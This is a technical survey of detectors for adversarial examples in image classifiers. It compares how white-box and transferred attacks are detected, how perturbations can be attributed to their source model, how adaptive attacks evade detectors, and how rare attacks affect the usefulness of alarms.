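A detector trained on attacks against one network may fail on attacks against another because of its training examples rather than transfer. In *Learning to Characterize Adversarial Subspaces*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained detectors on one attack and tested them on another, using attacks on ResNet and ShuffleNet (a compact convolutional network). They compared the LID and Mahalanobis detectors with a new one that learns from an image's nearest neighbours in feature space.

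These are the AUCs on CIFAR-10 for detectors trained on iterated FGSM and tested on Carlini-Wagner. Each cell gives Mahalanobis first and the neighbour-based detector second:

| Network attacked for training | Tested on attacks against ResNet | Tested on attacks against ShuffleNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 93.7% / 94.6% | 67.2% / 84.3% |
| ShuffleNet | 50.1% / 58.8% | 55.7% / 61.9% |

In the ShuffleNet column, detectors trained on attacks against ResNet did better than detectors trained on attacks against ShuffleNet itself, so the attacks against ResNet were more useful training examples. Training on attacks against a different network therefore doesn't always make a detector fail, although the ResNet column alone might suggest that it does.

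Mao and colleagues present this as a test on transferred attacks, but they change the attack algorithm along with the network. They also name the attacked network without saying which network they used to compute each test image. The results therefore show that detectors generalise poorly in some combinations, but show little about how white-box and transferred images differ.

The training set can greatly affect detection even when the network stays the same. Lu and colleagues retrained their LID detector on a mixture of confidence levels ($\kappa$) from 0 to 40. On CIFAR-10, the retrained detector caught 45% of white-box Carlini-Wagner images at $\kappa = 0$, down from 89%, although its training set was five times as large and still included images at $\kappa = 0$.

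### What a fair test has to match

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) recommends testing a detector first with an ordinary strong attack and then with a white-box attack designed to evade it. A transferred attack is worth testing only if the detector catches the first attack but not the second. If even the evasive white-box attack fails, a transferred version should fail too, since its maker knows less. This procedure has a different purpose from comparing the two kinds of attack and doesn't settle how to do so, because its reasoning doesn't apply to attacks that ignore the detector. The PGD results on CIFAR-10 show that a detector can catch nearly all ordinary white-box images and miss nearly all transferred ones.

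A comparison meant to reveal differences in features needs stricter matching:

1. Both attacks start from the same images, which the target classifies correctly when clean, and the detector compares both with the same clean set.
2. The algorithm and all its settings are the same, including confidence, and the researcher reports the perturbations' $L_2$ lengths.
3. Success means fooling the target. Fooling the source is not enough. The results list successes and failures separately for both kinds of attack.
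4. Among the successes, the researcher compares images that the target misclassifies by a similar margin. Otherwise the detector may only be registering how far each image has crossed the boundary.
5. The same detector, with a threshold set on clean images, scores both sets. The researcher repeats the test with detectors trained on white-box attacks, on transferred attacks and on clean images alone.
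6. The budget is small enough that the detector's scores are neither perfect nor at chance.

None of these experiments meets all six conditions. Chen and Wu's Mahalanobis result for EEGNet on the ERN data comes closest. It uses the same attack and budget, appears under two kinds of detector training, and is too large for failed attacks to explain, but the margins are not matched. Failed attacks also cannot easily explain the collapse of LID on transferred PGD images, although that collapse depends on detectors trained only on white-box attacks. The smaller gap that Lu and colleagues found on MNIST at the highest confidence remains when successful and failed attacks are separated. Their difference between 89% and 1% on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence, because only about 4% of the transferred images fooled the target.

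The remaining gaps all suggest that white-box attacks are easier to detect than transferred ones with LID or Mahalanobis scores. They do not establish a signature common to all white-box attacks, because the gap nearly disappears for FGSM on CIFAR-10 and reverses with feature squeezing. Goibert and colleagues' results are the best evidence that the gap can also disappear when attacks transfer between similar small networks.

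## Whether a perturbation reveals the model it was computed on

A detector that reads the target model's features looks for a signature that depends on that model. A perturbation may also carry a pattern in its pixels, left by the source model's gradients, that stays the same whichever network receives the image. A defender who could identify the source model from this pattern could check whether it was their own, which would indicate a white-box attack, or a different one, which would indicate a transferred attack.

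### Traces of the algorithm

The attack algorithm also leaves a trace in the perturbation. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish clean images from five kinds of attack: PGD, DeepFool, two versions of Carlini-Wagner and an adversarial patch. The attacks were computed on several convolutional networks, so the classifier had to recognise the algorithm regardless of the source network.

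On CIFAR-10, the classifier was right 57.5% of the time when given only the image and 94.2% when also given the true perturbation. A defender doesn't have the clean original needed to compute that perturbation, so Souri and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the original, then subtracted the reconstruction from the attacked image to estimate the perturbation. Accuracy with the estimate was also 94.2%. On Tiny-ImageNet, whose photographs are more varied, accuracy was 85.5% with the estimate and 95.7% with the true perturbation.

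Much of the trace that an attack algorithm leaves in a perturbation remains when the source model changes. In *PRAT*, Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to identify which of 13 attacks had produced an adversarial image, using images computed on one of three convolutional networks. Its accuracy averaged 74% on new images computed on the same network and 70% on images computed on the other two. Identifying the source model therefore requires a subtler trace that differs between models even when the algorithm is the same.

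### Traces of the source model

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, tested whether attacks on 135 small image classifiers carry information about the classifier they were computed on. The classifiers covered every combination of five architectures (three ResNets and two VGGs), three filter sizes, three activation functions and three levels of sparsity, which is the share of weights set to zero. A small convolutional network, the parser, had to predict these four properties without access to the classifiers.

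The parser received either the attacked image, the true perturbation, or an estimate of the perturbation from a denoising network. The middle column below gives its average accuracy on filter size, activation function and sparsity for ResNet-9 sources, where guessing would score 33%. The last column gives the share of images across all 135 classifiers for which it got all four properties right, where guessing would score 0.7%. All results are for CIFAR-10.

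| Attack | Average property: image / estimate / true perturbation | All four properties: estimate / true perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 78.8% / 94.2% / 96.9% | 72.7% / 82.0% |
| PGD, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 66.6% / 83.2% / 95.1% | 46.1% / 73.1% |
| PGD, $L_2$, 0.5 | 53.4% / 82.6% / 99.6% | 45.4% / 96.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 35.4% / 64.5% / 96.7% | 19.4% / 79.3% |

So the true perturbation carries a strong trace of the model it was computed on. The trace was much weaker for Square, a query-based attack that relies on random search, where average accuracy was only 44% even with the true perturbations.

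It is less clear whether the parser recognises a network's properties or the individual network. Its test images were new, but they came from the same 135 classifiers as its training images. Each combination of properties apparently had only one trained network, so the parser could have learned to recognise each network and associate it with its properties. Yao and colleagues' test on unseen architectures fits this explanation. A parser trained on attacks from one architecture quickly lost accuracy on another, even though the possible filter sizes, activation functions and sparsity levels were the same. A more direct test would have been to retrain each classifier from a new random seed and run the parser on attacks from the retrained classifiers.

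Accuracy also fell on unseen attacks. A parser trained on one $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ attack worked better on other attacks with the same norm than on attacks with the other norm. Training on a mixture of four attacks improved accuracy on every attack except Square. The number of PGD steps hardly mattered. Accuracy stayed above 93% when the parser was trained on 10-step attacks and tested on 80-step ones, or the reverse.

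In an earlier experiment, *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (Dotter, Xie and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a classifier could tell if an attacked image had been computed on AlexNet, VGG-16 or ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, it was right 83% of the time for $L_\infty$ FGSM and 50% for Carlini-Wagner, compared with 33% for guessing. Carlini-Wagner perturbations vary in size from one source model to another, so the classifier might have used size as a clue. Dotter and colleagues grouped images by perturbation size to rule this out, but the groups were too unbalanced to settle it. Size is a less likely explanation for the FGSM result, because FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the same amount whichever model it is computed on.

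None of these experiments includes a vision transformer as a source, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to attribute perturbations to both ResNets and transformers. The two families might be easy to separate, since their perturbations looked different in the examples that Bhojanapalli and colleagues published, but they did not train a classifier to tell the perturbations apart.

### From the source to the type of attack

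The argument that a defender could use this trace to separate white-box from transferred images has five premises:

1. Different source models leave different traces under the same algorithm.
2. The defender can recover enough of the trace from the received image alone.
3. The defender's classifier can recognise its own model's trace and reject traces from models it has never seen.
4. The attacker's source leaves a trace that differs noticeably from the target's.
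5. Each perturbation comes from a single source.

If all five hold, the defender can label an image white-box when the trace matches their own model and transferred when it does not.

Yao and colleagues' results with true perturbations support the first premise, at least for small convolutional networks. The third premise is untested. Their parser can only output properties it was trained to recognize, so it would assign an adversarial image computed on a vision transformer to some convolutional network. Researchers who study generated images call this a closed-set method. As *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) explains, an open-set method must also be able to flag an unseen source as unknown.

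The defender's task is easier than the parser's in one respect, because the defender only needs to know whether the source was their own model, not which of 135 models it was. The defender also has that model's parameters, so they could compute its gradient at the received image and check how well it matches the estimated perturbation. Yao and colleagues' parser does not use such information, so a defender might be more accurate.

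### Without the clean image

Whether the second premise holds depends heavily on the attack. When the parser was given an estimate of the perturbation instead of the true one, its accuracy at getting all four properties right fell by about 9 percentage points for FGSM and 60 for Carlini-Wagner. On Tiny-ImageNet, with ResNet-18 sources and Carlini-Wagner at its default setting, average accuracy per property fell from 89.4% to 35.3%, close to guessing. The true perturbation still contained a trace of the model, but the denoising network could not recover it.

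Small perturbations are generally harder to estimate. For $L_\infty$ PGD on CIFAR-10, the parser identified all four properties correctly from the estimated perturbation for 32.6% of images at a budget of 4/255 and 57.1% at 12/255. A white-box attacker can often succeed with a much smaller change than a transfer attacker needs, so the images the defender most wants to match to their own model may be the hardest to trace. A classifier trained on small white-box perturbations and large transferred ones could still score well, but it might be distinguishing them only by size.

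### Shared backbones

Many deployed models start from public weights, which weakens the fourth premise. *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (2023) points out that an attacker can compute adversarial examples on a downloaded copy and use them against the deployed system. If the company deployed the public model unchanged, these examples are white-box by definition, even though the attacker never had access to the company's system. If the company fine-tuned the model first, they are transferred. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) studies attacks computed on an original network and used against one fine-tuned from it.

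The pixel trace may not reveal whether a perturbation was computed on the public backbone or on the defender's fine-tuned version of it. *DeepTaster* (2022) found that a perturbation's frequency spectrum can identify the dataset its source model was trained on, across three architectures and even after fine-tuning. This persistence helps catch someone who has copied a model, but it is a problem for this defender because the two models may leave much the same trace.

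Yao and colleagues' experiments show how closely related models cause confusion. They attacked ResNet-9 classifiers with PGD at 8/255 and measured the accuracy of targets that differed from the source in chosen ways:

| Difference between source and target | Target's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None (white-box) | 0% |
| Sparsity | 10.9% |
| Filter size | 31.2% |
| Activation function | 50.1% |
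| All three | 66.3% |

Models that differed only in sparsity were almost as vulnerable to each other's attacks as to their own. The parser was also least accurate at identifying sparsity. With estimated PGD perturbations, it was correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 84.6% to 88.2% for the other three properties. Yao and colleagues conclude that attacks which transfer easily are hard to parse because the models' gradients are similar. If so, attribution is least accurate when the source model resembles the target, which is often when a transferred attack is most dangerous.

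Systems that identify speakers by voice show a similar pattern. In *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to predict which of four such models an attacker had used. It was 72.3% accurate overall and most accurate on the one model that was not a variant of ResNet-34.

A defender could instead modify their own model so that attacks computed on it carry a distinctive mark. *Sitatapatra* (2019) added different mathematical constraints to copies of a model and used a simple classifier to trace adversarial images back to the copy they were computed on. Coarse attacks with large perturbations were easier to trace. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) suggests that its own modified copies could be used to trace attacks in a similar way. Both methods help when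 the attacker has obtained a marked copy. Neither gives the original public model a mark of its own, although an attack computed on that model would lack the copies' marks.

### Several sources at once

Attackers often compute a perturbation on several models together to improve transfer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) recommends this strategy when the attacker cannot query the target. Dotter and colleagues expect their classifier to fail on such perturbations because one image would carry traces of several models, but they did not test this.

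A simple calculation shows how much the trace might weaken. Suppose an attacker takes an $L_2$ step along the sum of $K$ models' gradients, all equally long and at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity between the step and each model's own gradient is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}$$

With four models, it is 0.5, so each model's trace is fainter but still far above chance in an image with thousands of pixels. One could also train a parser on combined attacks, but there are about 13 million ways to choose four of Yao and colleagues' 135 classifiers, so the parser would have to recognise each model's trace in combinations it had never seen.

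Neither "white-box" nor "transferred" is quite right for a mixture, either, if the target is one of the four source models, because the attack is then partly white-box.

Other ways of improving transfer hid the source model less. With estimated perturbations at 8/255, the parser's average accuracy per property was 83.2% for PGD and 81.9% for a variant that adds momentum and random changes to the image at each step. The parser was much less accurate when the source model had been trained to resist attacks. Yao and colleagues attribute this to such models' smaller gradients, but $L_\infty$ PGD uses only the gradients' signs, so size alone cannot be the reason.

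### Different pixels, identical features

Even a classifier that perfectly identified which model a perturbation was computed on would not show that white-box and transferred attacks move the target's features differently. For example, a target might have four input pixels and features that all ignore the fourth. A white-box FGSM step might then be $\epsilon(1,1,1,0)$, because the target's gradient at the fourth pixel is zero. A transferred step from a model that uses the fourth pixel might be $\epsilon(1,1,1,1)$. The fourth pixel distinguishes the two perturbations, but both move the target's features by exactly the same amount.

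Some input changes also have no effect on a real network's output. *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) constructs "harmless" perturbations that, at any size, leave one network's output unchanged but significantly change another's. Adding one to an adversarial image changes the pixels but not the first network's output, so two perturbations can be easy to tell apart and still have the same effect on that network's output.

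If white-box and transferred images reliably produce different features in the target model, their pixels must contain enough information to tell the two kinds of attack apart. The target computes its features from the image, so a detector that separates the two kinds by those features is also a classifier of images. A classifier that fails to identify the source model from the pixels doesn't rule out a difference in features, since it may have missed that information.

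Telling attacks apart by their pixels doesn't establish how they affect features, so Souri and colleagues followed their classifier of attack algorithms with a separate measurement inside the attacked networks. For each filter, they calculated how sensitive the loss was to its weights, relative to the usual sensitivity for clean images. PGD stood out mostly in the final layers and DeepFool in the earlier ones, while the $L_\infty$ version of Carlini-Wagner affected almost all layers. Some of this contrast may come from how far each attack goes, since DeepFool stops near the class boundary and PGD does not. The measurement also tracks the loss's sensitivity to the weights, not how far the features moved.

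## What this means for building and testing detectors

Developers usually fit and test detectors on white-box attacks, which are easy to compute and nearly always succeed. This is enough only if transferred attacks produce the same pattern in the target model's features.

If the signatures match, a detector that catches 95% of successful white-box images should catch about 95% of successful transferred ones, and its developer does not need transferred images to build or test it. If the signatures differ, a detector fitted to white-box images may miss transferred ones. This would be the biggest problem when a company keeps its model private, because attackers are then more likely to use transferred images, and white-box tests would overstate the company's protection.

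The cautious choice is to test detectors on both white-box and transferred images. In Aldahdooh and colleagues' comparison, LID caught 94% of white-box PGD images and 3% of transferred ones. Testing on transferred images wastes some computing time if the signatures match, but skipping that test when they differ leaves a gap that nobody knows about.

### Fitting a detector to clean images alone

A detector trained on examples of attacks may learn patterns specific to those attacks. In experiments by Yun and colleagues on ImageNet, the LID detector had an AUC of 98.1% on PGD when its training included PGD, and 52.6% when it did not. One response is to fit the detector only to clean images, so that it doesn't learn patterns from any particular attack.

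Yun and colleagues built such a detector from their finding that white-box attacks amplify changes at a few layers. Without the clean original it can't measure that amplification, so it uses two substitutes. For the first, small networks $R_k$ learn from clean images to reconstruct the features at layer $k$ from those at the last hidden layer, $L$. The reconstruction error for a new image is

$$e_k(x) = \big\|\phi_k(x) - R_k(\phi_L(x))\big\|_2^2$$

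Suppose an attack has pushed the last layer toward "dog" while the earlier layers still look much as they did for a cat. The networks then reconstruct earlier features that would normally accompany a dog, and these don't match the real ones. The score rises with the average error and with how concentrated the error is in a few layers.

The second score comes from applying slight, learned changes to the image. It is high when the model's output changes a lot compared with its intermediate features. The detector converts each score to a standard normal value according to its rank among clean images, then squares the two values and adds them:

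$$\mathrm{RLT}(x) = r(x)^2 + l(x)^2$$

The threshold comes from the detector's scores on a separate set of $n$ clean images. For a false positive rate of $\alpha$, it is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th lowest score. With 5,000 images and a rate of 5%, that is the 4,751st lowest. The detector then wrongly flagged 5.58% of another 5,000 clean images.

Squaring a score's deviation from its usual value makes an unusually low score as suspicious as an unusually high one. This could help detect transferred attacks, because a detector trained on white-box examples learns only the direction in which those examples shift the score. Chen and Wu's results for Bayesian uncertainty suggest that transferred attacks sometimes shift it the opposite way.

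The detector did well against attackers who did not take it into account. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110 was 99.9% for FGSM and 96.0% for Square, a query-based attack. On ImageNet with a DenseNet-121, the AUC ranged from 91.2% for Carlini-Wagner to nearly 100% for PGD. The detector was less effective with a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, where its AUC was 84.5% for PGD and 88.2% for FGSM, although it was close to 100% for Carlini-Wagner.

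At a false positive rate of 5% and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99.3% of PGD images, 90.5% of Carlini-Wagner, 88.9% of AutoAttack and 84.8% of FGSM. The AutoAttack figure conflicts with the AUC of 99.99% that Yun and colleagues report for the same attack and network. Even at a false positive rate of 50%, the detector caught only 93.9% of AutoAttack images, and a detector with these catch rates can't have an AUC above 96.2%. The two results must come from different set-ups, and the lower one is the safer basis for planning.

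None of these tests used transferred attacks. Fitting the detector to clean images keeps it from specialising in white-box attacks at that stage, but its design may still favour them, because its designers chose its scores after studying how white-box attacks spread through a network. If a transferred image changed all the layers more consistently, the reconstruction errors might look normal. Goibert and colleagues' detectors, also fitted to clean images, did about equally well on white-box and transferred attacks, but only on small networks and simple images.

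Fitting the detector only on clean images also makes it sensitive to harmless changes in its inputs. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, the actual rate rose to 35.0% on images with added Gaussian noise and 78.8% on pixelated ones. Resetting the threshold on clean images altered in the same way brought both rates back to about 5%. However, a higher threshold also lets more attacks through, and this experiment did not measure how many more.

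### Detectors that read the image

If white-box and transferred attacks affect the target's features differently, a detector can avoid the problem by not using those features. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 statistics from the image itself. Nine describe its spatial frequencies, 39 its brightness gradients, and two its edges and texture. The last measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images. A small classifier then decides whether the image is adversarial.

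They trained the classifier on one attack and tested it on others, including DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of perturbed ImageNet pictures. Yang and colleagues call these images "naturally adversarial", but the creators of DAmageNet computed the perturbations so that they would fool many networks. The collection is therefore the closest thing to a transferred attack in the experiment. These are the results on DAmageNet for three types of classifier:

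| Classifier | Trained on PGD: accuracy / AUC | Trained on Carlini-Wagner: accuracy / AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.0% / 98.4% | 88.8% / 98.0% |
| Small neural network | 90.4% / 99.6% | 86.2% / 99.2% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 91.9% / 99.7% | 89.8% / 99.3% |

The AUCs are more encouraging than the accuracies. The small neural network trained on Carlini-Wagner had an AUC of 99.2% on DAmageNet but was only 86.2% accurate. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, any detector with that AUC has a threshold at which it is at least 93.6% accurate. The network still ranked attacked images above clean ones, but the threshold it learned from Carlini-Wagner was wrong for DAmageNet. Setting the threshold separately, on clean images, might recover much of the lost accuracy.

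Yang and colleagues say they kept DAmageNet for testing only, but they also report detectors trained on it. This inconsistency doesn't affect the results in the table, because those classifiers were trained on PGD or Carlini-Wagner examples.

The experiment suggests that pixel statistics learned from white-box attacks can help to detect images made for transfer. It can't show whether the two kinds of image affect a target's features differently, because the detector doesn't use those features. The experiment also doesn't match the two kinds of perturbation in size. In a further test on images designed to make vision-language models comply with harmful requests, detection accuracy rose from 86.8% at a perturbation budget of 16/255 to 98.2% with no limit. Transferred attacks often need larger budgets than white-box ones, so a pixel-based detector may catch them more easily just because their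 perturbations are larger.

Detectors that use pixel statistics can also rely on quirks of a dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* examined a detector that separated clean from attacked MNIST digits by their principal components, the main directions in which the images vary. It worked because border pixels in MNIST are almost always exactly zero, and attacks made them slightly positive. The difference in principal components disappeared on CIFAR-10. Resizing and compression also change pixel statistics, so a test on DAmageNet needs clean images that have been resized and compressed in the same way.

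### A detector for vision transformers

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *PROTEGO*, do use the target's features. Their detector is a single linear layer that reads a vision transformer's class token. They tested it on ImageNet with three transformers and six attacks:

| Attack | ViT-B/16: LID / Protego | ViT-B/32: LID / Protego | DeiT-Tiny: LID / Protego |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.1% / 99.8% | 74.7% / 96.7% | 81.0% / 100% |
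| Iterated FGSM | 88.0% / 99.0% | 70.1% / 92.5% | 87.9% / 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 65.4% / 97.9% | 63.1% / 95.5% | 71.5% / 99.9% |
| Momentum attack | 70.0% / 99.1% | 64.8% / 98.1% | 70.2% / 99.0% |
| Patch-Fool | 68.6% / 99.4% | 62.4% / 93.1% | 68.0% / 95.0% |

Protego's AUCs for the sixth attack, FGSM, were at least 99.7%. Two of the AUCs for ViT-B/32 are below 95%, although according to the abstract every AUC is above that.

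The momentum attack was designed to transfer, and Wu and colleagues discuss it as a black-box method. But they don't describe a separate source model, and they appear to have run every attack on the transformer they were testing. If so, all their results are white-box and provide no evidence about transferred images.

It is also unclear whether the detector could be deployed as described. Wu and colleagues define its distinguishing features by subtracting the clean image's features from the attacked image's, but a deployed detector has no clean version of the image to use. They acknowledge that this subtraction is often impossible and that their detectors carry over poorly from one model to another.

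### What the attacker knows about the detector

So far the attacker has ignored the detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* tests ten detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have its parameters or exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the parameters and training data.

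These levels concern the detector, whereas "white-box" and "transferred" concern the classifier. Combining the two gives six cases:

| Knowledge of the detector | Attack computed on the deployed classifier | Attack computed on another classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | zero-knowledge test | ordinary transferred attack |
| Type and training method | limited-knowledge test of a separate detector | limited-knowledge test of a detector built into the classifier |
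| Everything | perfect-knowledge test | unlikely in practice |

None of the three tests covers the ordinary transferred attack, which is the one most relevant to a private model. Carlini and Wagner do use transfer in their limited-knowledge test, but when the detector is a separate network, their attacker has the real classifier and a self-built copy of the detector. The images are therefore white-box for the classifier and transferred only for the detector.

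One of the ten detectors reads the inner layers of a ResNet. It caught 99% of images made by simple attacks such as FGSM. Against a zero-knowledge Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%. A perfect-knowledge attacker evaded it completely with perturbations that were 34% longer but still invisible. For the limited-knowledge test, they trained two copies of the detector on separate halves of the MNIST data. Images that evaded one copy also evaded the other 84% of the time, or 98% of the time when the perturbations were 28% longer.

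When a detector is built into the classifier, the attacker has to imitate the whole system. Carlini and Wagner tested such an attack on a network with an extra output class for adversarial images. Attacks computed on one copy of the network succeeded against another 98% of the time, the same rate as without the defence, and needed perturbations only 4% larger. Keeping the parameters secret therefore gave little protection, with or without the defence.

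The Bayesian uncertainty detector, which relies on randomly switching off units, was the hardest to evade. It caught 95% of zero-knowledge attacks on CIFAR-10. Perfect-knowledge attackers still evaded it 98% of the time, but their perturbations had to be about five times as large. To evade this detector, an image must fool many random versions of the network at once, which is close to what a transferred image has to do. Transferable attacks on CIFAR-10 also needed perturbations about four times the usual size. A white-box attack on a randomised detector may therefore resemble a transferred attack more than it resembles ordinary PGD.

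A signature that separates ordinary white-box images from transferred ones is of limited use to a detector because it describes attackers who didn't try to hide it. An attacker who knows that the detector relies on the signature can try to remove it.

### Feature-based detectors under informed attack

Yun and colleagues tested their own detector against an attacker who targeted it and the classifier together, with a budget of 8/255. They measured robust accuracy, which starts from the images that the classifier labels correctly when clean and subtracts the share of attacks that both fool the classifier and evade the detector. At a false positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy was 20.7% to 23.4%, so nearly four attacks in five succeeded. The same detector had caught 99.3% of PGD images from an attacker who ignored it.

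The attack's two aims, increasing misclassification and lowering the reconstruction score, conflict. On successful PGD images, the pixel changes that served each aim had a median cosine similarity of −0.76, so progress on one usually undid progress on the other. The attack still succeeded, so the conflict evidently makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it.

The choice of adaptive attack affects the result. A different attack, Orthogonal-PGD, left robust accuracy at 33.7% under the same budget and false positive rate. If Yun and colleagues had tested only that attack, the detector would have looked about 50% stronger. A robust accuracy figure is only an upper limit, since a better attack may lower it.

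Combining the detector with a classifier trained on attacked images gave a robust accuracy of about 93%, but the gain varies with the classifier. In another experiment, the detector raised a classifier's robust accuracy from 55.9% to 83.1%.

Detectors that measure distance in feature space are vulnerable too. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, July 2026) studied images with large, obvious perturbations that stop people from recognising the object while the model keeps its correct label. These are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples, but detecting them poses the same problem. On CIFAR-10, a Mahalanobis detector using a ResNet-18's features flagged every such image when the attacker ignored the detector. When the attacker took the detector into account, it flagged none, and the classifier still gave the correct label at least 99% of the time.

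A second detector, fitted to different data, failed in the same way. The attacker therefore needed to know only what kind of detector was in use, which agrees with Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge results. The detector was also weaker on a small vision transformer, where it caught only 43% to 50% of the images even when the attacker wasn't trying to evade it. A developer can't assume that a detector that works on a ResNet will work as well on a transformer.

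Borji's perturbations have a minimum size but no maximum, which may make detectors easier to evade than a limit of 8/255 would. The statistical indistinguishability attack shows that ordinary adversarial examples can also evade detectors. It searches for images that fool the classifier but whose hidden features follow the same distribution as those of natural images, so a distance-based detector has little basis for telling them apart.

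Borji also found that one version of the detector seemed to resist evasion only because of how its threshold was set. The threshold came from the same clean images used to fit the detector. On new clean images, the false positive rate was 77%, so the detector would catch many attacks just by flagging most inputs.

### Cross-checking a ResNet against a vision transformer

A defender can also run each image through both a ResNet and a vision transformer and raise an alarm when their labels differ. This check doesn't depend on a signature in the features, so it could work whether or not white-box and transferred attacks leave the same one. It relies on attacks failing to transfer between the two architectures, as when an image fools the ResNet but the transformer still labels it correctly. An image that fools both models also sets off the alarm if they choose different wrong labels.

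This check would have caught most images that the attacks of 2021 computed on a ResNet-50, since only about a quarter of them fooled ViT-B/16. The best recent method fools a standard transformer about nine times in ten at a similar budget, and the check would miss every image that gets the same wrong label from both models.

Models also disagree on clean images. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' ImageNet-only models were 77.4% and 77.8% accurate, so they could disagree on up to 44.8% of clean images if they never erred on the same one. If both models were 98% accurate on an easier task, the limit would be 4%. The cross-check is therefore more practical when both models rarely make mistakes.

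Mahmood and colleagues analysed a defence that combines the two architectures. It was highly robust against black-box attackers and lost no accuracy on clean images. They then gave the attacker access to both models. The attack blended the two models' gradients, giving more weight to the parts of the image the transformer attended to, and it broke the defence. A single perturbation can therefore fool two models even when attacks transfer poorly between them.

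An attacker may not need the defender's exact models, and could compute one perturbation on a public ResNet and a public transformer together. Mahmood and colleagues found transfer rates of about 90% within each family. If the perturbation kept those rates and the successes were independent, it would fool both of the defender's models about 81% of the time. The true rate could be lower, because one perturbation has to fool two models within the same size limit, or higher, because some photographs are easy to attack on any model. A developer who wants to rely on a cross-check should test it against attacks computed on a mix of model families.

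### Why query monitoring misses transferred attacks

Some defences store an account's recent inputs and search them for the near-duplicates that a query-based attack produces, instead of checking each image on its own.

Such a monitor cannot detect a purely transferred attack, because the attacker submits the finished image only once. If it fails, they can try another photograph, and the account's history still looks like a series of unrelated pictures.

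Hybrid attacks combine transfer with queries to the target. An attacker who refines a transferred image with queries sends near-duplicates, though perhaps fewer than in a query-based attack that starts from scratch. An attacker who uses the target's answers to train a source model may send many different, ordinary-looking images, which a near-duplicate monitor would also miss. A service that monitors queries therefore still needs a way to judge whether a single image is adversarial, and its developer can't learn how well that check works on transferred images from tests on query-based attacks.

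### When attacks are rare

Detection experiments often use equal numbers of clean and attacked images, but a deployed system may see very few attacks. Suppose it receives 100,000 images, of which 100 are attacked, and its detector has a false positive rate of 5%. The 99,900 clean images cause 4,995 false alarms. If the detector catches 88 of the attacks, about the rate that Yun and colleagues measured for AutoAttack, the share of alarms that are right is

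$$\frac{88}{88 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.7\%$$

Now suppose the attacks are transferred and the detector catches only 40 of them. The share falls to 0.8%. A person checking the alarms would go through about 126 images for each attack found, compared with about 58 in the first case.

A lower false positive rate helps more than a better catch rate. In one of Yun and colleagues' tests on FGSM, cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% reduced the share of attacks caught from 87% to 58%. In the example, that would mean 58 attacks caught and 999 false alarms, so 5.5% of alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct with 88 attacks caught, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. Fewer than five of 5,000 calibration images would lie above the threshold for that rate, so the threshold would depend heavily on chance.

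Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate. An AUC can hide poor performance at that rate because it averages over all false positive rates, including many that no service would accept.

When attacks are rare, it is also hard to notice that a detector is missing more of them. In the example, the system raises 5,083 alarms when it catches 88 attacks and 5,035 when it catches 40. The number of false alarms would typically vary by about 70 by chance between batches of 100,000 images, so a drop of 48 would not stand out. A company is therefore unlikely to learn from the number of alarms that its detector misses transferred attacks, and would have to test the detector on transferred images to find out.
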